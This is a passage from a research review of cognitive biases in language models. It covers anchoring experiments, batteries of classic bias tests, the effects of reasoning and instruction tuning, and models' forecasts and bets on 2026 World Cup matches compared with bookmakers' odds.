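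The range exaggerates how unstable anchoring is, though. Half of the combinations differ from the other half only in how they treat outliers, so there were 1,215 distinct setups. Each covers a single question, which a model may or may not be able to answer from memory. Close anchors also magnify noise. A chance difference of 5 points between two estimates gives an index of 0.5 if the anchors are 10 points apart, but 0.05 if they are 100 points apart. Some extreme values would therefore appear even if every model had the same modest bias.

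Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real. She recommends that researchers publish their hypotheses, prompts and planned analysis before collecting data, and report every combination they planned to test. Without such a plan, a single index from one model and one prompt is weak evidence for or against anchoring.

### The same number from two sources

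Jhang preregistered his main experiments and tested more recent models. He asked 50 factual questions with numerical answers and set the anchors by multiplying or dividing the correct answer by 1.5. In some prompts he described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true answer was higher or lower. In others he attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source."

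He ran each prompt in a separate call and requested the answer in two formats, either as one estimate or as five estimates with weights. These are the average log indexes:

| Model | Random number, one estimate | Reliable source, one estimate | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 0.56 |
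| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.95 | −0.37 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost completely ignored random numbers but moved their estimates nearly halfway toward the same numbers when those came from a reliable source. The 95% confidence intervals for the two models' anchoring indexes for random numbers lie between −0.15 and 0.10, which rules out an effect as large as the one usually found in humans.

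The open models' results are too noisy to interpret in the same way. Qwen3-8B's interval runs from −0.20 to 2.24, so its index of 0.95 does not establish extreme anchoring. For gpt-oss-120b, the interval runs from −0.92 to 0.97, so the index of 0.04 is no evidence that the model resists anchors.

Some of the models may have ignored the random numbers because they could recall the answers. In a screening round, Jhang classed 80% to 85% of the unanchored answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini as known, compared with 70% for Claude, 40% for gpt-oss-120b and 15% for Qwen3-8B. He therefore excluded GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini from his formal tests of anchoring and reported their indexes only descriptively.

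But recall can't fully explain the results for GPT-6.1 Sol. If it had known 80% of the answers and stuck to them, and had adopted the source's exact figure for the rest, its index for the reliable source would have been about 0.2, but it was 0.43. Unless the main questions were much harder than the screening ones, the model sometimes replaced a correct answer with the source's wrong one, but did not do this when given a random number.

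### When using an anchor is reasonable

A person who has a rough idea of a river's length and then reads a figure in an encyclopedia should move toward that figure. How far depends on how accurate each number is likely to be. Suppose the person's own estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of *s* and the source has a typical error of *r*. If the errors are independent and neither number tends to be too high or too low, the best combination is

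new estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × source's figure, where *w* = *s*²/(*s*² + *r*²).

Raising the source's figure by 100 km raises the new estimate by *w* × 100 km, so the anchoring index is *w*. If the source is as accurate as the person's own estimate, the ideal index is 0.5. If the source's typical error is half the person's, the ideal index is 0.8. The ideal index is zero for a random number, because it carries no information about the river, and for any anchor if the person already knows the exact length.

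An index of 0.45 therefore reflects a serious error when the anchor comes from a wheel, but may be sensible when it comes from a reference book. Jhang similarly notes that his "reliable" figures were all wrong by a factor of about 1.5, so models that followed them became less accurate, even though following them was a reasonable response to the prompt.

Many experiments leave it unclear whether an anchor is informative. Two of Valencia-Clavijo's five prompts describe the anchor only as a number the reader received or saw, without mentioning that it was random. Even the question "Is it more or less than 65%?" may imply that 65% is plausible, because people rarely ask such questions about absurd numbers. Some of what researchers count as anchoring could be a reasonable inference of this kind.

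The point spread in a football bet is a highly informative anchor because professional oddsmakers set it. Suppose a model would estimate a margin of 2 points without seeing the spread, and it gives a spread of 6.5 half the weight. Its estimate becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6.5 = 4.25, which is still below the spread and so still favors betting on the underdog. The same holds for any weight below 1, so anchoring on the spread can't by itself change which team the estimate favors betting on.

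Anchoring shrinks the difference between the estimate and the spread, from 4.5 points to 2.25 in this example, so random variation between calls is more likely to reverse the implied bet. The estimate is also no longer an independent check on the spread. A researcher can get one by asking for the margin in a prompt that doesn't mention the spread.

### Asking for five estimates

People often become more accurate when they make several estimates and average them. Jhang tested whether something similar would make models less biased. The model gave five estimates in one reply, each with a weight between 0 and 1, and Jhang calculated the weighted average.

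In one question, he described a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asked for the probability that the man drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one figure. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

The format did not reliably reduce anchoring. Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but the confidence interval for the change includes zero. The index for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20, also well within random variation. The models that were already unaffected by random numbers had almost no anchoring to reduce.

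The format sometimes made other judgments worse. In one test, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. The answers from gpt-oss-120b fell short of 100% by an average of 7.2 points when it gave one estimate and 17.9 points when it gave five. One possible reason is that no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread among the five pulls the average down. However, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average shortfall decreased slightly, from 24.9 points to 20.7.

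A follow-up with four models, including Qwen3-8B, compared several formats on problems where the models could calculate the correct probability from the given facts. The average error was 5.1 percentage points for a single direct estimate, 7.8 for several unweighted estimates and 10.5 for several weighted ones. When Jhang asked the models to work through the arithmetic, the error fell to 0.8. For a given set of estimates, using a weighted rather than an equal average changed the error by only about 0.05 points. Asking for weights increased the error because it changed the estimates that the models produced.

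Jhang also tried changing the scale. In a pilot with four problems, GPT-4o mini's high-anchor and low-anchor estimates differed by 3.3 percentage points when it answered on a scale from 0 to 100 and by 0.9 points on a scale from 0 to 13. In a larger study of four models, without anchors, switching from the 100 scale to the 13 scale cut the share of answers that repeated a percentage from the problem from 31% to about 1%. But it also raised the average error by 6.8 points, apparently because an unfamiliar scale is harder to answer on.

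### Do stronger models anchor less?

Earlier studies disagree about whether more capable models are less prone to anchoring. The study that introduced SynAnchors, the source of 30 of Jhang's 50 questions, tested 11 models and found less anchoring in the larger ones and in those that reason before answering. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found less anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. But Lou and Sun (2026) found that stronger GPT models still anchored, even when told to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

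These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lou and Sun compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were not trained to work through a problem before answering, as later reasoning models are. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step may not have the same effect as that training. The negotiations also differ from the wheel experiment because an opening price is evidence of what the other side will accept, so a good negotiator should take it into account.

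Jhang's results support the view that recent models resist random numbers, at least on factual questions. They are weaker evidence on whether reasoning is responsible, because Gemini 3.8 Flash showed hardly any anchoring even at the low reasoning setting. Its index was 0.04 at that setting and 0.03 at the high one. The index for the reliable source fell more, from 0.22 to 0.01. With more reasoning, the model may have relied more on its own knowledge, although the confidence intervals overlap.

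A model's susceptibility to anchors may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Owusu and Feldman found that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate.

The rule that turns scores into probabilities shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is choosing between its preferred answer and the anchor, and seeing the anchor raises the anchor's score by 1. At temperature 1, a confident model that gave the anchor a probability of 2% would then give it 5%. An uncertain model that gave it 45% would then give it 69% and change its answer. The calculation is the same whether or not the preferred answer is correct.

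Zheng found a similar pattern with irrelevant pictures, which affected investment choices most when the models had little confidence in their probabilities. If confidence protects a model from such influence, good results on factual questions may not carry over to forecasts, because a model can't recall the margin of a future game the way it can recall the length of a river.

### Tracing anchoring inside models

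Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman also looked for the parts of a model through which an anchor affects the answer. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments and turned each into a multiple-choice question with nine numerical options, including the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. Before each question, the prompt mentioned a number on a slot machine. A control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens.

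The study used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. The anchors moved the average answer in the expected direction in all four models. Adding the shifts from the low and high anchors gives rough anchoring indexes of 0.25 and 0.34 for the two Qwen models and about 0.08 for both Llama models.

To trace the effect, the researchers used the difference between two of the model's scores:

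*m* = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option.

Anchoring lowers *m*. The researchers treated the model as a network in which each connection carries one component's output to another. For each connection, they measured how much its signal changed between the control prompt and the anchored prompt, then multiplied that change by an estimate of how strongly the signal affects *m*. They ranked the connections by this product, from largest to smallest.

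They then checked the ranking by intervening in the model. They ran the control prompt but overwrote all except the top-ranked connections with their values from the anchored prompt. If *m* is 4 with the control prompt, 1 with the anchored prompt and 3.4 in this mixed run, the top-ranked connections have recovered (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 80% of the difference.

With the top 5% of connections, they recovered between 41% and 92% of the difference for low anchors and between 86% and 107% for high anchors. Values above 100% mean the mixed run overshot. A random 5% of connections recovered almost none of it. About two-thirds of the top connections for low anchors were also among the top connections for high anchors, which suggests that a model handles both in much the same way.

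The important connections were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models but in earlier layers of the Llama models. Training to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered most. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of its own connections for low anchors recovered 92% of the difference, but the top 5% from the instruction-trained version recovered only 29%. Someone who found a way to block anchoring in one version would therefore have to test it again in the other.

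These connections may not be specific to anchoring. The slot machine in the control prompt showed no number, so the comparison may also have picked up connections that the model uses to read any number and match it to an option on the list. The model needs those connections to use informative numbers, so disabling them could do more harm than good. A control prompt in which the slot machine showed a number that isn't among the options would help distinguish these general connections from any that are specific to anchoring. Owusu and colleagues also caution that their results are for multiple-choice questions and may not hold when a model writes out its own estimate.

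The number of options mattered even within that format. With nine options, both anchors pulled the instruction-trained Qwen model in the expected direction on 66% of the questions. With two options, they did so on only 2%, and the high anchor moved its answers down by an average of 42% of the distance between the options. The model tended not to choose the number on the slot machine, perhaps because it treated a number that matched one of only two options as a trick. The basic Llama model showed no such change. Both anchors pulled it in the expected direction on 85% of the questions with nine options and 87% with two.

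## Large batteries of classic biases, and why their results conflict

Anchoring is one of many biases that psychologists have documented in people, and researchers often test models on a battery of them. The results conflict on how biased models are, and even on whether newer models are more or less biased than older ones.

### Early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Many of the first batteries used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 anchored on irrelevant numbers, judged the probability of events from anecdotes, and rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), an operations-management study, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues found human-like biases in about half of their tests of ChatGPT.

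*A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, from the Wharton School, describes six preregistered experiments totaling 40,000 trials. The researchers told the models to play a participant in a study and repeated each condition 1,000 times. GPT-3.5 was biased in four of the six experiments and GPT-4 in all six, though often less strongly.

On some tasks GPT-4 did far worse than GPT-3.5, the less capable model. One was the Linda problem, a conjunction problem like those given to Jev. It asks whether an outspoken philosophy graduate is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. Choosing the second answer is the conjunction fallacy. GPT-4 chose it in 98.7% of trials, compared with 8.5% for GPT-3.5.

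Other biases ran opposite to the human ones. GPT-4 showed reversed anchoring, and GPT-3.5 showed a reversed endowment effect, as did the models later tested in *Sparks of Rationality*. The Wharton researchers thought training data was an unlikely source of these reversals, because a model that learned its biases from human writing should be biased in the same direction as people.

### Human-like preferences and accurate beliefs

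Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2022 and 2024. They asked each model 16 classic questions, 100 times each. Six were about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble, and ten were about beliefs, such as the Linda problem. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human mistake) or neither.

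In one preference question, the model starts with a hypothetical $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000. It then starts with $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the sure option leaves it with $1,500 and the gamble leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000, with equal probability. Most people take the sure amount in the first case and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the sure amount in both cases every time.

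The large, newer models gave human-like answers to the preference questions about 27 percentage points more often than their predecessors, and rational answers to the belief questions about 41 points more often. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave rational answers to all ten belief questions, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

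Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, and that more data and computing power help models correctly answer questions about beliefs. They did not test either explanation.

### Preferences and beliefs can both take either format

It would be easy to read this as a finding about choices and estimates, since choosing seems to express a preference and estimating a belief. But researchers can ask about either in both formats, as these tasks from the same study show:

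| | Choice task | Estimation task |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Accept or turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | Decide how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in a stock |
| Belief | Pick the more probable description of Linda | Give the probability that a man who enjoys mathematical puzzles is an engineer, when he comes from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers |

Choosing between gambles and pricing them are both preference tasks. The two football questions are both about beliefs.

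The published results let us separate the two divisions, at least roughly. All six preference questions were choice tasks. Bini and colleagues list three belief questions that asked for a number. The other five belief questions were choice tasks, leaving aside two about overconfidence. The four largest models gave mostly rational answers in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question for belief questions that asked for a choice, 9 of 12 for those that asked for a number, and only 5 of 24 for preference questions.

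The large difference is therefore between preferences and beliefs within the same format. We can learn little from the small difference between formats, because the questions also differed. Unlike the gamble experiments, none of these comparisons pairs a choice question with a numerical question about the same thing.

In a separate investment task, Bini and colleagues showed models price charts for 1,000 stocks and asked how much they would invest in each. In an earlier study, people had invested more when the most eye-catching price movements were gains. By the researchers' main measure, only the larger Claude model clearly did the same. The smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less in such stocks, and the larger GPT and Gemini models mostly just lost this tendency. Bini and colleagues still conclude that larger models behaved more like people.

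A forecasting task shows that numerical beliefs can be biased as well. The models saw a chart of a series in which each value depends on the previous one:

*x*ₜ = μ + ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + random shock.

With μ = 0 and ρ = 0.6, a value of 20 should on average fade to 12 after one step and to 1.6 after five. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher, so they expect unusual values to last too long. The larger models forecast the next value about correctly, but they made the same mistake as people when forecasting five steps ahead. They also made it for the next value when the researchers told them the form of the equation, though telling people the form had no such effect.

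### Turning an estimate into multiple choice

A much larger battery combined choices and estimates in a single score. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million responses from 45 models for *The Bias is in the Details*. Averaged over eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

The researchers scored every task as multiple choice, including those that normally require a number. In their anchoring example, the prompt mentions that 130,000 people traveled on Florida's interstates last year and then asks how many people live in the state. The state's population is above 20 million, so an answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased.

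If a question about the population of Florida offers the options 200,000 and 20 million, a model that would have estimated 23 million without the anchor and 17 million with it picks 20 million either way, so it appears unbiased. A model that picks 200,000 may have anchored, or it may not know the population. Comparing its answers after a low and a high anchor would distinguish the two, but the score only counts biased answers. The number of options can also matter. In the study by Owusu and colleagues, one model's anchoring almost disappeared when the researchers cut the options from nine to two.

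Guessing also affects the score. In another example, a person enters a room where people are laughing and has to say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that guesses at random is scored as biased two-thirds of the time, but answers unrelated to the question count as unbiased. This may help explain why Llama 3.2 1B appeared hardly more prone to anchoring than Llama 3.3 70B, with biased answers in 36% and 35% of cases. The 57.3% for the smallest Qwen model may reflect confusion as much as bias.

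The overall average also depends on which biases the battery includes. GPT-4.1 gave biased answers in less than 1% of tests of confirmation bias (favoring what one already believes) but in 47% of tests of representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype). Compared with the least detailed prompts, more detailed ones reduced some biases and increased others. The share of biased answers fell from 28% to 13% for availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) but rose from 33% to 48% for overattribution (explaining behavior by character instead of circumstances).

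### Familiar questions

Two batteries can give conflicting results even for the same model family and the same problem. GPT-4 nearly always got the Linda problem wrong in the Wharton study but got it right all 100 times in the study by Bini and colleagues.

The two teams used different prompts. The Wharton researchers had the model play a research participant. Bini and colleagues asked it for a choice, a confidence level and a brief explanation, in that order, so writing the explanation could not have helped it choose. The teams also used different temperature settings and may have used different versions of GPT-4. The published results don't show which of these differences mattered.

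A model may also answer such a well-known problem correctly because of contamination, since many texts explain the problem and give the solution. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly but failed an edited version, which shows that success on the famous version can be misleading. Bini and colleagues kept most of their questions close to the published wording, so some of the improvement on belief questions could come from better recall.

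Contamination could also make a model look more biased. Texts about the Linda problem usually explain the right answer, but texts about gambles often describe what most people chose. A model trained on more of these texts might therefore become more accurate about beliefs and more human-like in its preferences, which is the pattern Bini and colleagues found.

One of their experiments suggests that knowing about a bias doesn't prevent it. Telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 percentage points. For the three questions based on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles, they then added a summary of the theory's founding paper and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes. The share of rational answers to those three questions was 29 percentage points lower than with the instruction alone.

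### Copying what people prefer

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether models copy human preferences stated in the prompt. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B that the two were worth the same but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In other runs they swapped the names.

The models then chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, so it was always worth 10. A sure 10 in either currency was just as good, but 37.5% of the simulated participants took it only when it was in the currency that people preferred. When the sure amount was 5, half the value of the lottery, 17% still took it only in the preferred currency.

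People might have a good reason to prefer one currency, so a model that follows their preference isn't necessarily making a mistake. Yechiam and Tarabeih therefore ran a second experiment in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Because 12 is more than 11, this preference isn't evidence that people like Tenits better. The models still favored Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always inferred in its written replies that people preferred Tenits.

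The prompt may have encouraged this inference, because it introduced the examples with the wording that people "tend to treat them differently," which suggests that people favor one currency. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would have made the same inference.

Another experiment measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models accepted or rejected a series of coin-flip bets that won $6 or lost an amount from $2 to $7. Yechiam and Tarabeih summarized the answers as

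λ = ½ × (6/smallest rejected loss + 6/largest accepted loss).

A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5 has a λ of ½ × (6/5 + 6/4) = 1.35, so it weighs losses about 35% more than gains.

Before the bets, the models read about an invented experiment in which people had been either loss averse or drawn to gains. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after the loss-averse description and about 0.93 after the gain-seeking one. Whether the experiment had 10,583 participants or 43 made almost no difference.

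Abstracts of real research had a similar effect. After reading the abstract of a review that estimated human λ at 1.96, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.79. After reading one that estimated it at 1.07, the model had a λ of 1.04, close to its λ of 1.09 without any abstract. However, the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so part of this effect came from following that instruction.

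The copying weakened when GPT-4o answered all the bets at once instead of one at a time. In that format, what it had read about people affected only the bet with equal gains and losses, where accepting and rejecting are equally good on average.

These experiments show that models often follow human behavior described in a prompt, even when that behavior is irrelevant or clearly biased. They are only indirect evidence of how similar descriptions in the training data affect models. But a researcher who quotes human results in a prompt may create the bias the test is supposed to measure.

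### Reasoning and conversational models

Neither Bini and colleagues nor Yechiam and Tarabeih tested models trained to reason at length before answering. Models with that training behave differently, at least when choosing between gambles.

Ge and colleagues gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same choices between gambles. They compared the answers with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the gamble with the higher mean payoff. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the agent's at between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5.

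The reasoning models also gave nearly the same answers when the researchers reversed the order of the gambles or described gains as losses. These changes strongly affected the conversational models, even more than they affected people. The trend toward human-like preferences that Bini and colleagues found may therefore not extend to reasoning models.

When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities of some gambles with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the conversational models moved much further from maximizing the mean payoff and became more human-like. The leading reasoning models changed less, but smaller open reasoning models often changed considerably. A model may therefore appear less rational when it has to work out the probabilities than when it can multiply the stated numbers.

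The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to resemble classic problems without copying them. People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of the payoff-maximizing agent, probably because such problems are designed to elicit choices that don't maximize payoff.

Reasoning doesn't remove every bias in preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* found that a small Qwen3 model with reasoning turned on usually chose the option with the higher mean payoff and showed little loss aversion. But the model often preferred a bet with known odds to an equivalent one with unknown odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. The four largest models that Bini and colleagues tested preferred the known odds in every run. The Qwen3 model in *Sparks* also almost never gambled when told to feel fear, however good the odds.

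Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better at resisting framing but no better at resisting anchoring. In their example of framing, the model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon is better, with an 89% success rate. Reasoning helps with a calculation like this, but it may help less with anchoring, when the model doesn't know a fact and has only a misleading number to go on.

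### Instruction tuning

Most chat models are trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning), but they don't all respond to gambles in the same way. Ge and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, and the one also trained on mathematics came much closer to maximizing the mean payoff.

They also examined Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. One version is for conversation and the other for reasoning, and both started from the same base model. The developers trained each version first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

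Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect from the last two stages, so they suspect the example answers made the versions diverge. This is some evidence against the idea that training on feedback makes preferences human-like, because the pairs of better and worse answers serve a similar purpose to feedback. But the models were fairly small, and the result comes from a few gambles.

### Human data or a rational benchmark

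Researchers also disagree about what to compare models with. The conversational models Ge and colleagues tested were far from the payoff-maximizing agent, but they weren't much like people either. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. A study that compared these models only with the payoff-maximizing agent would find them biased, and a reader could easily assume the biases were human ones.

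Batteries also differ in which answers they count as rational, so a model that always took the sure option would be scored as rational in one and biased in another. In the $1,000 and $2,000 question, Bini and colleagues counted only taking the sure amount in both cases as rational. They would have classed a model that gambled both times as neither rational nor human-like, although its choices would be just as consistent. In an example from Knipper and colleagues, the model chooses between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the sure 100 counts as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average.

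Some supposedly biased answers are correct. Another of Knipper and colleagues' examples involves an electrician and a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other wears dress pants and a shirt, and the question is which is the therapist. Picking the person in the shirt counts as a bias because either could be the therapist. But suppose that half of electricians and 1% of therapists wear overalls, and that the rest wear dress clothes. The odds that the person in the shirt is the therapist are then (0.99 × 0.5) to (0.01 × 0.5), or 99 to 1.

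## Forecasts of real matches and events

No published study appears to have repeated, with language models, the experiment in which people kept picking favorites against unfair spreads. The closest substitute comes from the 2026 soccer World Cup. Several research groups collected models' forecasts before each of the 104 matches, so the models could not have learned the results in training. But none of the groups altered the handicaps, soccer's version of point spreads, so their results are only indirect evidence about favorite bias.

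The evidence from American football is so far little more than anecdotal. *Human NFL analyst extends lead over GPT with 9-6 record* (Zaksheske, 2026) describes a betting contest in which GPT got 5 of its first 15 picks right. Someone tossing a coin would get 5 or fewer right about 15% of the time.

### Picks against the handicap

In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) had six models fill in a card before every match, with web search and the highest reasoning settings available. On each card, the models predicted the result after 90 minutes and the exact score, picked the side to back against a bookmaker's handicap, and made four other predictions.

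The models picked the bookmaker's favorite to win in 86% to 90% of matches, although favorites won only 64%. This gap is not a bias, because the models were asked who would win, without a handicap. If every favorite has a 64% chance of winning, a forecaster who always picks the favorite will be right 64% of the time, and picking some underdogs at random would lower that score.

The handicap is a better test. The models' picks against the handicap were right 52.9% to 58.7% of the time, compared with 53.8% (56 matches) for always taking the favorite. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models took the favorite, and the accuracy isn't enough to work it out. Suppose no bets tied, so that underdogs beat the handicap in the other 48 matches. A model with 55 correct picks, the lowest total, could have taken as few as 7 favorites, if it was right about all 48 of the underdogs' matches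 and 7 of the favorites', or as many as 103, if it was right about 55 of the favorites' matches and none of the underdogs'.

The public data leave out the models' predictions, but the project's website shows the card for each match, so someone could count how often the models picked the favorite. The cards still wouldn't allow a fair comparison between a choice and an estimate, because the prompt required all seven answers to fit the stated score. A model that predicted a 2–1 win for the favorite, with a handicap of 1.5 goals, had to pick the underdog on the handicap, whatever it would have picked if asked separately.

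### Why the most likely score is not the expected margin

An exact score would be the wrong number to compare with a handicap pick even if the model gave it separately. A simple model of soccer treats the two teams' goals as independent and gives a team that averages λ goals a probability of scoring exactly *k*:

P(*k*) = λᵏ*e*⁻λ / *k*!

If the favorite averages 1.5 goals and the underdog 1.1, the most likely score is 1–1, with a probability of 12%. But the favorite wins 46% of the time, draws 26% and loses 28%, and its mean margin is 0.4 goals. A forecaster could therefore correctly name 1–1 as the most likely score and the favorite as the most likely winner.

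The same arithmetic explains why models can reasonably predict few draws. The six models each predicted between 8 and 14 draws, and 27 occurred. A draw is seldom the most likely of the three results, even when the teams are equally strong. If two teams average 1.3 goals each, they draw 26% of the time and each wins 37% of the time. A perfect forecaster who had to pick one result per match might predict even fewer draws than the models did.

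The predicted scores look more suspicious, because 28% of them were 2–1. In the simple model, 2–1 is the most likely score only if one team averages at least two goals and the other at least one, which makes at least three in total. World Cup matches averaged 2.9 goals, so 2–1 should have been the best guess mainly in unusually open matches. The models may have chosen 2–1 because it looks typical, but their other predictions on the card could also explain it. A model that had predicted a winner, a goal for each team and more than 2.5 goals in total could not give a score lower than 2–1 without contradicting them.

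### Shared misses

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for the probability of each result and a virtual bet of up to $100. They describe eight matches that all four models got wrong by backing the favorite.

These eight seem to come from the knockout rounds alone. Over the whole tournament, the four agents agreed on the most likely result in all but eight matches. Even the most accurate agents were wrong in 33, so all four must have been wrong together in at least 25 matches.

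Misses of this kind can't show a bias, however many there are. A forecaster who always picks the most likely result misses only when a favorite fails to win. Over ten matches in which the favorite has a 70% chance of winning, that forecaster will miss three on average, even if every probability is correct.

The agents' top picks won more often than the agents' probabilities implied, the opposite of what we would expect if the agents overrated favorites. This is only weak evidence that the agents underrate favorites in general, because favorites also won more often than the bookmakers' odds implied. Teams with about a 62% chance according to the odds won 78% of the time.

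### Similar probabilities, different bets

The agents' probabilities for each match were close to the bookmakers', with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. They did not neglect draws either. On average they gave a draw a probability of 22.7% to 23.8%, compared with 22.9% in the odds. Their bets were much less alike:

| Agent | Bets placed | Bets against the market favorite | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
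| Claude | 73 | 58% | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini | 103 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 104 | 5% | +10.3% |

These bets had no handicap, so a winning bet on an underdog paid more than one on a favorite. A bet is worth making when the team's probability of winning multiplied by the payout per dollar is more than 1. If a bookmaker returns $4.80 per dollar on an underdog and the agent gives that team a 25% chance, the average return is 0.25 × $4.80 = $1.20 per dollar. Claude's many bets against favorites may therefore have followed from its probabilities, even though they lost money. We can learn little from the returns, because staking $100 on the favorite in every match would have made 10%.

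Grok's bets are harder to explain. It bet on all 104 matches, even though the odds included a margin of about 5%, so an agent that agreed with the bookmakers would expect to lose about 5 cents per dollar on any bet. The size of its bets correlated strongly with the probability it gave its pick of winning (0.85) but hardly at all with how far that probability exceeded the bookmakers' (0.13).

Ding and colleagues compare Grok's pattern to the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets. But a Kelly bettor stakes nothing without an advantage over the odds, however likely the team is to win. Grok's pattern looks more like the one Simmons and Nelson describe in people, who answer the easier question of who will win instead of which bet is good. The public data contain every probability, price and stake, so a researcher could measure a belief-choice gap directly by counting the bets that were unprofitable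 by each agent's own probabilities.

### Probabilities against the closing odds

Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, collected 8,736 forecasts of the same matches from seven models. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score,

Brier score = Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of result *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that result occurred and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving each of the three results a probability of one third scores 0.67.

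With web search about two hours before kickoff, the models scored between 0.497 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.529 (Qwen 3.7 Max). The bookmakers' closing odds scored 0.498, and no model was reliably better.

A model can have a considerable favorite bias and still score close to the odds. If the odds are accurate and a model adds 10 percentage points to every favorite's chance, taking 5 from each of the other two results, its expected Brier score rises by only 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015. Gemini is unlikely to have a bias that large, because its score was within about 0.008 of the odds' score even after allowing for chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large scored about 0.02 worse than the odds, so they could have a bias of that size.

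Schröder and colleagues found no consistent bias when they compared the probabilities of home wins, draws and away wins with the results. At a World Cup, however, the "home" team is usually just the one listed first. The study's data are public, so someone could repeat the comparison for favorites and underdogs.

Models that search the web may also copy the odds. The share of explanations that mentioned odds was 60 percentage points higher with search than without it. A forecast that matches the market could therefore reflect the bookmakers' judgment more than the model's own, so a test for favorite bias should include forecasts made without search.

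The study also tested whether naming a score first distorts the probabilities that follow. In half the prompts, the model chose the most likely score and then gave probabilities, and in the other half it gave the probabilities first. The average Brier scores differed by less than 0.001, so choosing a score first did not make the probabilities detectably worse.

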